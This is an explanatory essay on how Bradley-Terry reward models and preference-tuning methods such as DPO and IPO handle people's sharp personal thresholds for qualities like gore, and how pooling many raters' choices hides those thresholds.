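# Learning reward models when people have sharp personal thresholds

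## Reward models, comparisons and personal thresholds

A reward model is a program that estimates how much people would like a language model's response and gives the response a score. Developers build reward models from human judgements and use the scores to train or steer the language model. A typical reward model gives a response the same score for every user, which is a reasonable simplification for qualities on which tastes differ by degrees. Graphic detail, profanity, dark humour and medical bluntness are harder cases, because a person may accept them up to a point and reject everything beyond it, and that point differs from person to person.

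Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example of how far judgements can diverge. In an exchange from what is now known as the DICES dataset, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters in the United States, 35 called the exchange safe, 61 called it unsafe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers hypothesise that generations of racial violence have made Black raters more sensitive to lynching.

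The percentages represent only about nine White raters and sixteen Black raters. Both groups were divided, and about seven Black raters did not call the exchange unsafe. Race shifts the odds of a judgement here but does not determine it, so a model that replaced "everyone" with "the average member of each group" would still get many individuals wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these choices. In the last step, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language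 model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into one number. In a typical recent case, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added such a layer to an existing model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trained the model on human comparisons in a single pass. Longer training gave worse results.

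A choice between two responses is not a number, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly always they use the Bradley-Terry model. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Applied to responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it reads:

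P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss over all recorded comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Reward gap | Chance that a person picks the higher-scored response | Loss if the person does | Loss if the person picks the other |
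|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

If the reward model scores one option far above another and a person chooses the lower-scored one, that choice adds a lot to the loss, and training narrows the gap between the scores. Choosing the higher-scored option adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to widen the gap further.

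The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that the absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as safety gating may need a further calibration step. No score, not even zero, marks the border between what a person accepts and what they refuse.

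The formula also places all responses on a single scale, which ties the odds of different comparisons together. If people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, Bradley-Terry implies that they prefer A to C by six to one, whatever A and C contain.

The randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula can be explained in at least two ways. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to random errors in a person's perception. The person adds an error to the reward of each response and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the Bradley-Terry formula results. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula from annotators whose choices are fixed. Each response has one true reward, each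 annotator departs from it by a personal bias, and the randomness comes from drawing an annotator at random.

A probability of 62% may therefore describe one hesitant person, or a crowd in which 62% firmly choose A and 38% firmly choose B. We cannot distinguish these cases using a single label per pair with no record of who gave it. The second derivation also assumes that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows the same distribution for every prompt and every pair. Taken literally, this means that annotators' biases would have to vary as much over punctuation as over gore.

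The comparisons are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a reward-modelling dataset, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to depend largely on people's choices between other, similar texts.

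Once the rewards exist, the language model's training balances two aims: a high average reward, and closeness to a reference copy of the model from before this stage. A coefficient β sets the weight of the second aim, which developers measure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution. The trained model should produce a response with a probability proportional to

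(reference model's probability of the response) × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, and A's reward is higher by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference for A among people. With β at 1, the trained model would write A about 1.6 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, it would write A about 148 times as often, so A would make up 99.3% of the output. Real training only approximates this solution, but a low β still makes the model write A almost exclusively when its lead in reward is modest.

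According to the RLHF Book, most preference tuning still relies on Bradley-Terry reward models, while tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, have moved to rewards from automatic verification. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses an existing Bradley-Terry reward model to score open-ended quality, which cannot be checked this way, and cautions that the scores are unbounded and noisy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers another approach, which scores responses against written criteria. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and so makes the same assumptions about how people choose.

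### Severity and the personal threshold

Severity is how much of a sensitive quality a response contains, measured here on a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). For part of their data, Homan and colleagues used a coarser scale with four degrees of harm: benign, debatable, moderate and extreme.

A personal threshold is the severity beyond which a particular person finds a response unacceptable. Each quality needs its own scale, since someone may tolerate heavy swearing but not gore. The threshold can also change with the request. The same person may want clinical detail in an answer about wound care but reject it in a bedtime story. Two responses on opposite sides of a person's threshold form a boundary pair for that person, but may well not form one for someone else.

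Raters of the lynching exchange may have had different thresholds, but they may also have disagreed about how severe it was. Even a rater with a very low threshold could have called it safe if they did not connect the phrase with racial murder and saw only a harmless errand. Raters also answered a long list of safety questions, and the researchers counted the exchange as unsafe for anyone who answered "unsafe" to any of them, so the 61 may have had quite different objections. One verdict per person on one exchange shows that people disagree, but it is not enough to work out anyone's threshold.

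### Three meanings of "sharp"

People who call a preference sharp may mean a jump in value, a near-certain choice or an absolute priority. These properties often occur together, but they are distinct, and each places different requirements on a reward model.

With a jump in value, a person's liking for a response drops suddenly at one point as its severity rises, instead of declining gradually. Economists call that point a cutoff, and Truong, Adamowicz and Boxall (2015), in *Modeling non-compensatory preferences in environmental valuation*, define it as the point where "utility abruptly changes". The drop doesn't have to be large to fit this definition. If crossing the threshold lowers a response's reward by one unit and the pair is otherwise equal, then under the Bradley-Terry model, the person still chooses the response beyond the threshold 27% of the time.

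Near-certain choice, where a person almost always picks the response they like better, doesn't require a threshold. A reader might always choose the shorter of two answers even though their liking falls smoothly with every added word. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing the preferred response depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten turns a gap of 0.5 into a gap of 5, which raises that probability from 62% to 99.3%. This makes the curve of liking against severity steeper but doesn't add a jump to it.

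Absolute priority means that no other merit can make up for crossing the threshold. Research on consumer and travel choices has studied this most closely. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, distinguish compensatory choice, in which a strong point can offset a weak one, from non-compensatory choice, in which it sometimes cannot. A tenant who refuses to look at any flat above a certain rent, however beautiful the flat is, makes a non-compensatory choice. Cantillo and Ortúzar (2005), in *A semi-compensatory discrete choice model with explicit attribute thresholds of perception*, model such rejections by removing an option once any of its attributes passes the person's threshold.

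Giving a threshold absolute priority means making the penalty for crossing it infinite rather than finite. Brathwaite and colleagues describe models that set the value of an option beyond the threshold to minus infinity, which removes it from consideration. With a finite penalty, a response beyond the threshold can still be preferred if it is good enough in other respects. But if both responses lie beyond the threshold, an infinite penalty makes the difference between their values infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so Bradley-Terry gives no probability. Yet a person who finds both unacceptable may still consider one worse.

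The evidence is mixed on which kind of penalty suits real people. Swait's *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs* (2001) argues from earlier findings that people may treat their cutoffs as soft and cross them despite a penalty. In an experiment with hypothetical choices, his model with finite penalties did better than one that first screens options out and then compares the rest. Truong and colleagues estimated cutoffs from people's choices instead of asking for them. Their model fitted better than a purely compensatory one, but its results differed somewhat from those of a model that used the cutoffs people reported. The threshold a person states may therefore differ from the one that best explains their behaviour. All of this work concerns commuting, environmental goods and the like. It makes thresholds for text plausible but does not show how common or how hard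 they are.

### A running example

Later sections use a small invented example for their calculations. Ten people judge two responses, A and B, that continue a crime story and differ only in how graphically they describe a wound. A has severity 0.3 and B has severity 0.7. All ten enjoy vivid writing, so each person values a response at its severity if it is under their threshold. A response over their threshold is worth −5 to them, however far over it is. Seven people have a threshold of 0.9, and three have a threshold of 0.5.

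| | Value of A (severity 0.3) | Value of B (severity 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people, threshold 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Three people, threshold 0.5 | 0.3 | −5 |

The values are on the same scale as the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the difference between two values is a reward gap. A and B are a boundary pair for the three people with the lower threshold and an ordinary pair for the other seven. The three have a large jump in value at 0.5, but they do not have an absolute priority, because −5 is finite and they could in principle prefer a good enough version of B.

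The example is easier to model than real life would be because everyone agrees on the severity of each response, the thresholds stay fixed, and no other quality affects people's judgements.

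## What a Bradley-Terry model does with one person's threshold

Take one of the three people in the running example whose threshold is 0.5. This person values a response at its severity up to 0.5 and at −5 beyond that. With only one person, there is no disagreement, so any remaining problem comes from the formula or from how developers fit it.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows such a jump. Its smooth curve maps reward gaps to probabilities but doesn't constrain how the reward changes with severity, so the reward can drop as suddenly as the person's liking does.

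| Severities of the two responses | Reward gap | Chance that the person picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0 | 50% |

The difficulties begin when developers don't know the rewards and have to estimate them from the person's choices.

### A gap with no best size

Suppose the person compares A (severity 0.3) with B (severity 0.7) many times and picks A every time. The loss for each choice is −log σ(gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap fits best. A gap of 4.6 gives A a 99% probability of being picked, and a gap of 6.9 gives it 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in the probability of picking B adds about 2.3 to the gap.

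A person can produce unanimous data without being perfectly consistent. With the true gap of 5.3, all twenty choices go to A about 90% of the time. Datasets also typically have only one label per pair, which makes the record for each such pair unanimous by necessity.

Unanimous choices set a lower limit, or floor, on the plausible size of the gap, but no upper limit. In the table below, the floor is the gap at which the given number of choices would all agree one time in twenty. The last column shows the effect of adding a penalty of half the squared gap to the total loss. This is a simple form of regularisation, which means discouraging extreme values.

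| Choices, all for A | Floor under the gap | Best-fitting gap without a penalty | Best-fitting gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | infinite | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | infinite | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | infinite | 5.2 |

The penalty keeps the fitted gap finite, but the gap triples as labels accumulate, although the person has not changed. With 100 choices or more, it falls below the floor. Stopping the training early also keeps the gap finite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that pushing rewards towards infinity barely lowers the loss past a certain point, so training slows down there. In both cases, the fitted gap depends on the developers' settings as well as on the person.

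Real reward models differ widely in how often their scores imply a near-certain preference. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) ran two public reward models on the same 8,552 pairs of responses and converted the scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. One model assigned a probability of at least 99% to the response people had chosen on 1,795 pairs, and the other did so on 167. The first model also assigned the chosen response less than 5% on 1,184 pairs. A large gap in scores is therefore poor evidence that a person's choice was near-certain.

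*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes how the infinite gap affects the language model's training. If the gap between A and B is infinite in A's favor, the ideal trained model never writes B, whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the model close to the reference model.

For a real boundary pair, never writing B may be exactly what the person wants. But the same thing can happen with an ordinary pair. If someone who prefers one response 80% of the time compares the pair three times, there is about a 50% chance that they pick that response every time, and the best fit then rules out the other response completely.

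Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, is the most prone to drift towards infinite reward gaps. Fisch and colleagues show that β can slow this drift but cannot change its endpoint. DPO also controls only how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If no response appears in more than one pair, a sufficiently flexible language model can therefore minimise the loss while giving both responses in each pair almost no probability, and instead generate text that is not in the training data.

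A separate reward model gives some protection because, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, it usually underfits near-certain choices and so keeps rewards finite. Fisch and colleagues use this by training a reward model first, then training the language model to match the differences between its rewards. This worked better than DPO on a set of summaries they had deliberately biased by length.

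Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO maximises the probability that a response wins a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, whereas standard training with Bradley-Terry rewards in effect maximises the logarithm of the odds of winning, which has no upper limit.

In the simplest example, the reference model writes two responses equally often and people always prefer the first. Each response's reward is its chance of beating a random draw from the two, with a draw against itself counting as half a win. The first response therefore gets a reward of 0.75 and the second gets 0.25, a gap of 0.5. The trained model writes the first response 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 0.1, so β again controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

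The drawback of IPO is that the jump is much smaller. In this two-response case, IPO gives an 80% preference a gap of 0.3, and the gap for complete rejection is less than twice as large. Even that difference is lost when a pair has only one label. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that IPO's practical loss pulls every labelled pair towards the same margin over the reference model, whether the two responses fall on opposite sides of a threshold or differ only by a comma. With β at 1, a language model that meets this target exactly still writes B more often than A if the reference model writes B more than 1.65 times as often as A.

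*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds one of its safety training methods on IPO, the bounded version, and notes that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the term that keeps the model close to its reference model. IPO keeps reward gaps from growing without limit, but it doesn't help locate a person's threshold.

### Fragile predictions near certainty

Near-certain choices also disturb a model's predictions about other pairs. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, the probability of choosing response i over response k is 0.99, and the probability of choosing k over response j is 0.02. This pattern is expected from a person who accepts i and j but finds k unacceptable.

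If the person never compares i with j, the formula fills in the answer. Response i leads k by 4.60 and j leads k by 3.89, so i leads j by the difference, about 0.70. That difference is small compared with the two leads, and a slight change in the first probability can alter it completely:

| P(i over k) | Lead of i over k | Lead of i over j | Implied P(i over j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
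| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 5.32 | 0.995 |

(Xu and Kankanhalli print about 0.96 for the last case, but their own formula gives 0.995.)

Even a hundred comparisons of i with k may fail to distinguish these cases. A person who chooses i with probability 0.9801 has a 13% chance of choosing it all hundred times. Comparisons with an unacceptable response therefore provide very little information about which of two acceptable responses the person likes better. Developers need to ask the person to compare the acceptable responses directly.

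Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in trained language models. They created artificial preference data about dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third and left out the comparison between the first and third. After DPO training on these data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's preference on the missing pair could swing from near 0 to near 1 after a fairly small change in the data. The swings were less marked when the first animal beat the second only half the time. Some large swings fell outside the range that the theory predicts. The researchers tentatively attribute these to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

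They also found a case in a real reward model. A user asks for a poison that would make someone ill, and the preferred reply asks why the user wants to know. The researchers added a sentence to this reply in which the assistant says it isn't sure it wants to tell. The reply's probability of beating a long, harmful answer fell only from 99.9% to 98.2%. Its probability of beating a shorter, vaguer harmful answer fell from 95% to 44%, so the reward model favoured the harmful answer.

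The added sentence lowered the reply's score by about 3.3 in both comparisons. In the first, the reply led by so much that the loss made little difference. Checking that a reward model ranks obvious boundary pairs correctly can therefore miss large errors in its scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls it "preference instability" when an edit reverses a reward model's choice without changing the meaning or people's preference.

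Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strong preferences. They suggest that fragility may be tolerable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. They also prove that a related model, fitted to rankings of three or more responses, is less sensitive, although rankings cost more to collect.

### A slope instead of a step

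Choices between A and B show that the person's liking drops somewhere between severities 0.3 and 0.7. They don't show where it drops, or whether it does so all at once. Suppose a neural network learns the rewards of A and B correctly and draws a straight line between them:

| Severity | Person's value | Reward on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (A) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.7 |
| 0.55 | −5 | −3.0 |
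| 0.7 (B) | −5 | −5 |

The person slightly prefers the response at 0.45 to A, but the network predicts they will pick A 88% of the time. Given responses at 0.45 and 0.55, on opposite sides of the threshold, the person picks the milder one 99.6% of the time, but the network predicts 79%. A language model trained on this reward would avoid vivid writing that the person enjoys. The reward would also penalize a small step over the threshold much less than the person would.

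Training methods can lead networks to smooth rewards in this way. Researchers measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), a paper on learning from demonstrations, notes that dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, shrinks this constant in every layer. Some developers also penalise steep rewards because the networks that estimate future reward have trouble representing sharp changes.

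Theoretical work often assumes smoothness. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss comes to predict choices accurately as data accumulate, provided that the true choice probabilities vary smoothly with the numerical representation of the text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the true reward has a limited Lipschitz constant, so it treats very different scores for similar responses as a sign of error. But when a person has a sharp threshold, the reward should change steeply there, and a method that removes steepness everywhere would remove that change too.

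Direct measurements are scarce. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured several reward functions for images and found maximum ratios between 0.0018 and 0.0025. These figures depend on how distance is defined in the image generator's internal space, and they come from successive stages of image generation, so they don't show how a text reward model would behave at a person's threshold for gore.

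*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem. The researchers tested four reward models on prompts with several equally correct answers. The models scored a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one 93% to 99% of the time. But they gave two equally good or equally bad answers nearly the same score, meaning within a tenth of the spread in scores, only 35% to 45% of the time. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

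Learned rewards can separate good responses from bad ones and still vary a great deal among responses that deserve the same score, so excessive smoothness is not the only problem. For the person in the example, the reward should drop steeply at the threshold and stay flat beyond it, and these results cast doubt especially on whether a learned reward would stay flat. A direct test would score a severity ladder, a set of responses to one prompt that differ as little as possible except in severity, and compare the scores with one person's judgements. None of these studies did that.

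Viswanathan and colleagues address this by converting the scores into levels. They run the reward model several times with dropout, group responses whose scores are hard to tell apart, and give each group a whole number. For one of the four models, this raised the share of equally good or equally bad pairs with matching scores from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of correct answers that clearly beat incorrect ones from 97% to 83%. The method places the steps between levels according to the model's uncertainty, which may have nothing to do with the person's threshold. Models with an explicit threshold term try to estimate where that threshold is.

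### No mark for "unacceptable"

A Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so the rewards have no fixed zero. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, developers could add a different constant to each prompt's rewards, and the model would fit the choices equally well.

Suppose every candidate response to a prompt is beyond the person's threshold, and they have to choose between two with severities 0.7 and 0.9. They pick each half the time, as they would with two equally good acceptable responses, so we can't tell from their choices whether either response is acceptable. We can't tell from a strong preference either, because a reward gap of 5 may separate an acceptable response from an unacceptable one, or a bad response from one the person finds far worse.

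The overall reward level for each prompt also does not affect the language model's ideal solution. Raising all rewards for a prompt by the same amount multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels out. The language model learns to favour the least disliked responses without any sign that the person would reject them all. A refusal or a much milder answer could reveal the problem only if the person has compared it with the others. The missing level matters most when developers use the score as a filter, or generate eight responses and keep the best, since the best of eight may still be unacceptable.

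Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would set the prompts' reward levels relative to each other, but one arbitrary constant would remain for the whole dataset, so the cutoff for "acceptable" would still be unknown. A network assigns a level to every prompt because the same weights score them all, but that level comes from how the network generalises, not from anything the person said. To determine the level from the person's judgments, developers need acceptability labels, in which the person answers yes or no about a single response.

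### Absolute priority and large penalties

A developer might imitate absolute priority by subtracting a large finite penalty from the reward of every response beyond the person's threshold. Whether this works depends on how much a response's other merits can add to its reward.

Suppose a response's merits add between 0 and M to its value. The hardest comparison is between an acceptable response with no merits and an unacceptable one with all of them. For the person to pick the acceptable response 99% of the time, the penalty for being unacceptable must be at least M + 4.6. That is 5.6 if M is 1, and 14.6 if ten separate qualities can each add 1. If the merits have no upper limit, no finite penalty is large enough for every response.

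The developer could compress the merits into a limited range without changing their order. But a Bradley-Terry model calculates the probability of each preference from the gap between two merits, so compression would also turn strong preferences between acceptable responses into weak ones.

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that real utility is bounded, because people can perceive only so many differences and some responses are as good as any could be. Even if they are right, a reward model's scores can exceed that limit, and training a language model on those scores tends to find responses for which they do. In one of their experiments, 80% of the comparisons favoured following instructions correctly and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the resulting rewards first became more accurate, then hedged more and more while its accuracy fell. Similarly,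 a penalty that outweighs every merit in the comparisons might not outweigh the merits that a language model discovers when it is trained on the rewards.

A very large penalty creates another problem because some training algorithms, such as GRPO, divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt. In a group of eight with one response beyond the threshold, a difference of 0.2 between two acceptable responses shrinks to about 0.11 if the unacceptable one is worth −5, and to about 0.01 if it is worth −50. With the larger penalty, the language model would learn to avoid the unacceptable response but learn hardly anything about which acceptable one to write. The person's choices can't determine the size of the penalty either, since unanimous choices set no upper limit on the gap between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

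The Bradley-Terry formula can fully represent only one of the three meanings of "sharp", a jump in value. It can approximate near-certain choice with a large reward gap, and it can imitate absolute priority as long as the other merits stay within a known range. Near-certain choice can also make a jump undetectable. If a person always picks the response they like better, however small the difference, we can learn only their ranking of the responses from their choices. Someone who likes milder responses better at every severity has the same ranking whether their threshold is at 0.5, at 0.8 or doesn't exist.

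## What pooling many people's choices erases

Developers usually pool labels from many people without recording who gave which label. Pooling can completely hide personal thresholds, even if everyone has one. A graph of one person's acceptance against severity has a single step, at their threshold. But the share of the crowd that accepts a response is the share whose threshold is at least as high as the response's severity, which is one minus the cumulative distribution of thresholds.

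With the ten people in the running example, the share who accept a response falls in visible steps. All ten accept responses up to severity 0.5, seven accept those between 0.5 and 0.9, and nobody accepts those above 0.9. In a large crowd with many different thresholds, the steps blend into a smooth curve. The table below assumes that thresholds follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution centred on 0.6 with a scale of 0.1, so the share of people who accept a response of severity s is σ((0.6 − s) / 0.1).

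| Severity | Person with threshold 0.5 | Person with threshold 0.7 | Share of the crowd that accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | accepts | accepts | 95% |
| 0.5 | accepts | accepts | 73% |
| 0.6 | rejects | accepts | 50% |
| 0.7 | rejects | accepts | 27% |
| 0.9 | rejects | rejects | 5% |

One hesitant person could produce the same percentages as this divided crowd. A smooth pooled curve is therefore no evidence that anyone's preferences are smooth, and telling the two cases apart requires several judgements from the same people. Pooling also smooths comparisons. As a response becomes more severe, it passes more people's thresholds, so fewer people pick it over a mild one. A reward model fitted to their choices learns a gradual slope, even though each person's liking drops abruptly at their own threshold.

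*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves a hypothetical average user who may match no real person well. In the running example, the average threshold is 0.78, but none of the ten people has that threshold. A model that used 0.78 as its cutoff would allow a response at 0.75, which three people reject, and block one at 0.85, which the other seven enjoy.

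### The outcome of the running example

Suppose each of the ten people picks whichever of A and B they like better. Seven pick B and three pick A. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces this 70% share exactly with a reward gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so the reward model ranks B first.

Whether B is the better response on average depends on how much the three people dislike it:

| Value of B to the three people | Share who pick B | Fitted gap in B's favour | Mean value of A | Mean value of B |
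|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| −0.1 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

A is much better on average in the first case, and B is much better in the second. The labels are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these labels can distinguish them. Asking the same ten people again would not help, because they would give the same answers.

If people chose less consistently, the labels would contain more information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the seven people, who prefer B by only 0.4, would pick it 60% of the time, and the three who value it at −5 would pick it 0.5% of the time. B's pooled share would be 42%, so A would win. If the three valued B at −0.1 instead, its share would be 54%, so B would win. Both results would be correct, because the seven people's inconsistent choices reflect how weak their preference is. But if everyone's reward gaps were more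 than about 2.3 times as large, the seven would pick B often enough for it to win even when the other three strongly prefer A.

Random choices do not solve the problem in general. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that two populations can choose a response equally often and still differ in how much they value it on average, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Suppose only one person in ten has the low threshold and values B at −5. B's share is then 53.9%, the same to the first decimal as when three in ten value it at −0.1. Yet B's mean value is 0.13 in the first population and 0.46 in the second, while A's is 0.3 in both. Someone who already rejects B 99.5% of the time barely changes the labels by disliking it even more.

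### How training enlarges a majority

When β, the weight on staying close to the reference model, is low, training makes the language model almost always write B, even though B won only a moderate majority of the choices. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the ideal trained model's odds of writing B rather than A are the pooled odds, 7 to 3, raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of B over A | Share of B in the output |
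|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With β at 0.1, the three people would almost never see the response they prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which minority preferences have almost no effect on what the model writes. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, even a 51% to 49% majority is enough for the trained model to write only the majority's choice.

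The reference model can also cause a collapse, because its odds multiply those in the table. If it writes A 99 times as often as B, then with β at 1, B makes up only 2.3% of the trained model's output despite its 70% support. A perfect reward model would not prevent this. Xiao and colleagues show that the output is certain to match people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model writes all valid responses equally often, which real language models do not do. When they drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

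A remedy called preference matching replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output. In theory, the trained model then produces each response with probability proportional to e^reward, which gives the 70% and 30% in the example. To keep the text natural, the practical version does this only for responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. In tests with β at 1, it reduced a measure of mismatch between the language model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. With β at 0.1, the closest match came with less predictable text and responses almost twice as long.

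Matching the proportions preserves variety but ignores personal thresholds, because the model writes B 70% of the time for everyone, including the three people who reject it. The mean value would be −0.62, compared with 0.3 for always writing A and 0.58 for giving each person the response they prefer.

### Ranking by Borda count

With two responses, the pooled reward model gives the higher score to the one people pick more often. With more than two, it has to combine many win rates into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking results when choices depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing.

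Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher actual one.

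We can show this with thresholds by adding two responses to the running example. C has severity 0.45, which all ten people accept, and D has severity 0.95, which all ten reject. People pick the response they value more and toss a coin if they value both equally.

| Response | Severity | Mean value | Borda count without D | Borda count with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
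| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.7 | −1.01 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.95 | −5 | not included | 0.05 |

Adding D changes the winner from B to C, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Everyone prefers C to D, but the three people who reject B are indifferent between B and D, so adding D helps B less than C. Adding a paraphrase of A instead would also put C first. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates are common because language models often express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

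Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this dependence on the other responses remains even with unlimited data. In one of their invented examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. They also analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. When the alternatives were sampled evenly, Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in the sampling made a different answer rank highest.

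Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with all four responses, the seven people could return B to first place by pretending to prefer A to C.

#### When Borda count agrees with mean utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks responses by mean utility if people's departures from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response (with a mild extra condition). These assumptions may be a reasonable approximation when people differ in many small, unrelated ways, but thresholds violate both. The distributions differ because all ten people give A the same value, while their values for B are either 0.7 or −5. The departures aren't independent because someone who rejects B will also reject every more severe version.

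Borda count, a response's average percentile in people's own rankings, helps explain what pooling loses. The three people with the low threshold rank B below both A and C whether they value it at −5 or at −0.1. A drop in B's value, however large, therefore affects its Borda count only through the number of other responses B falls behind.

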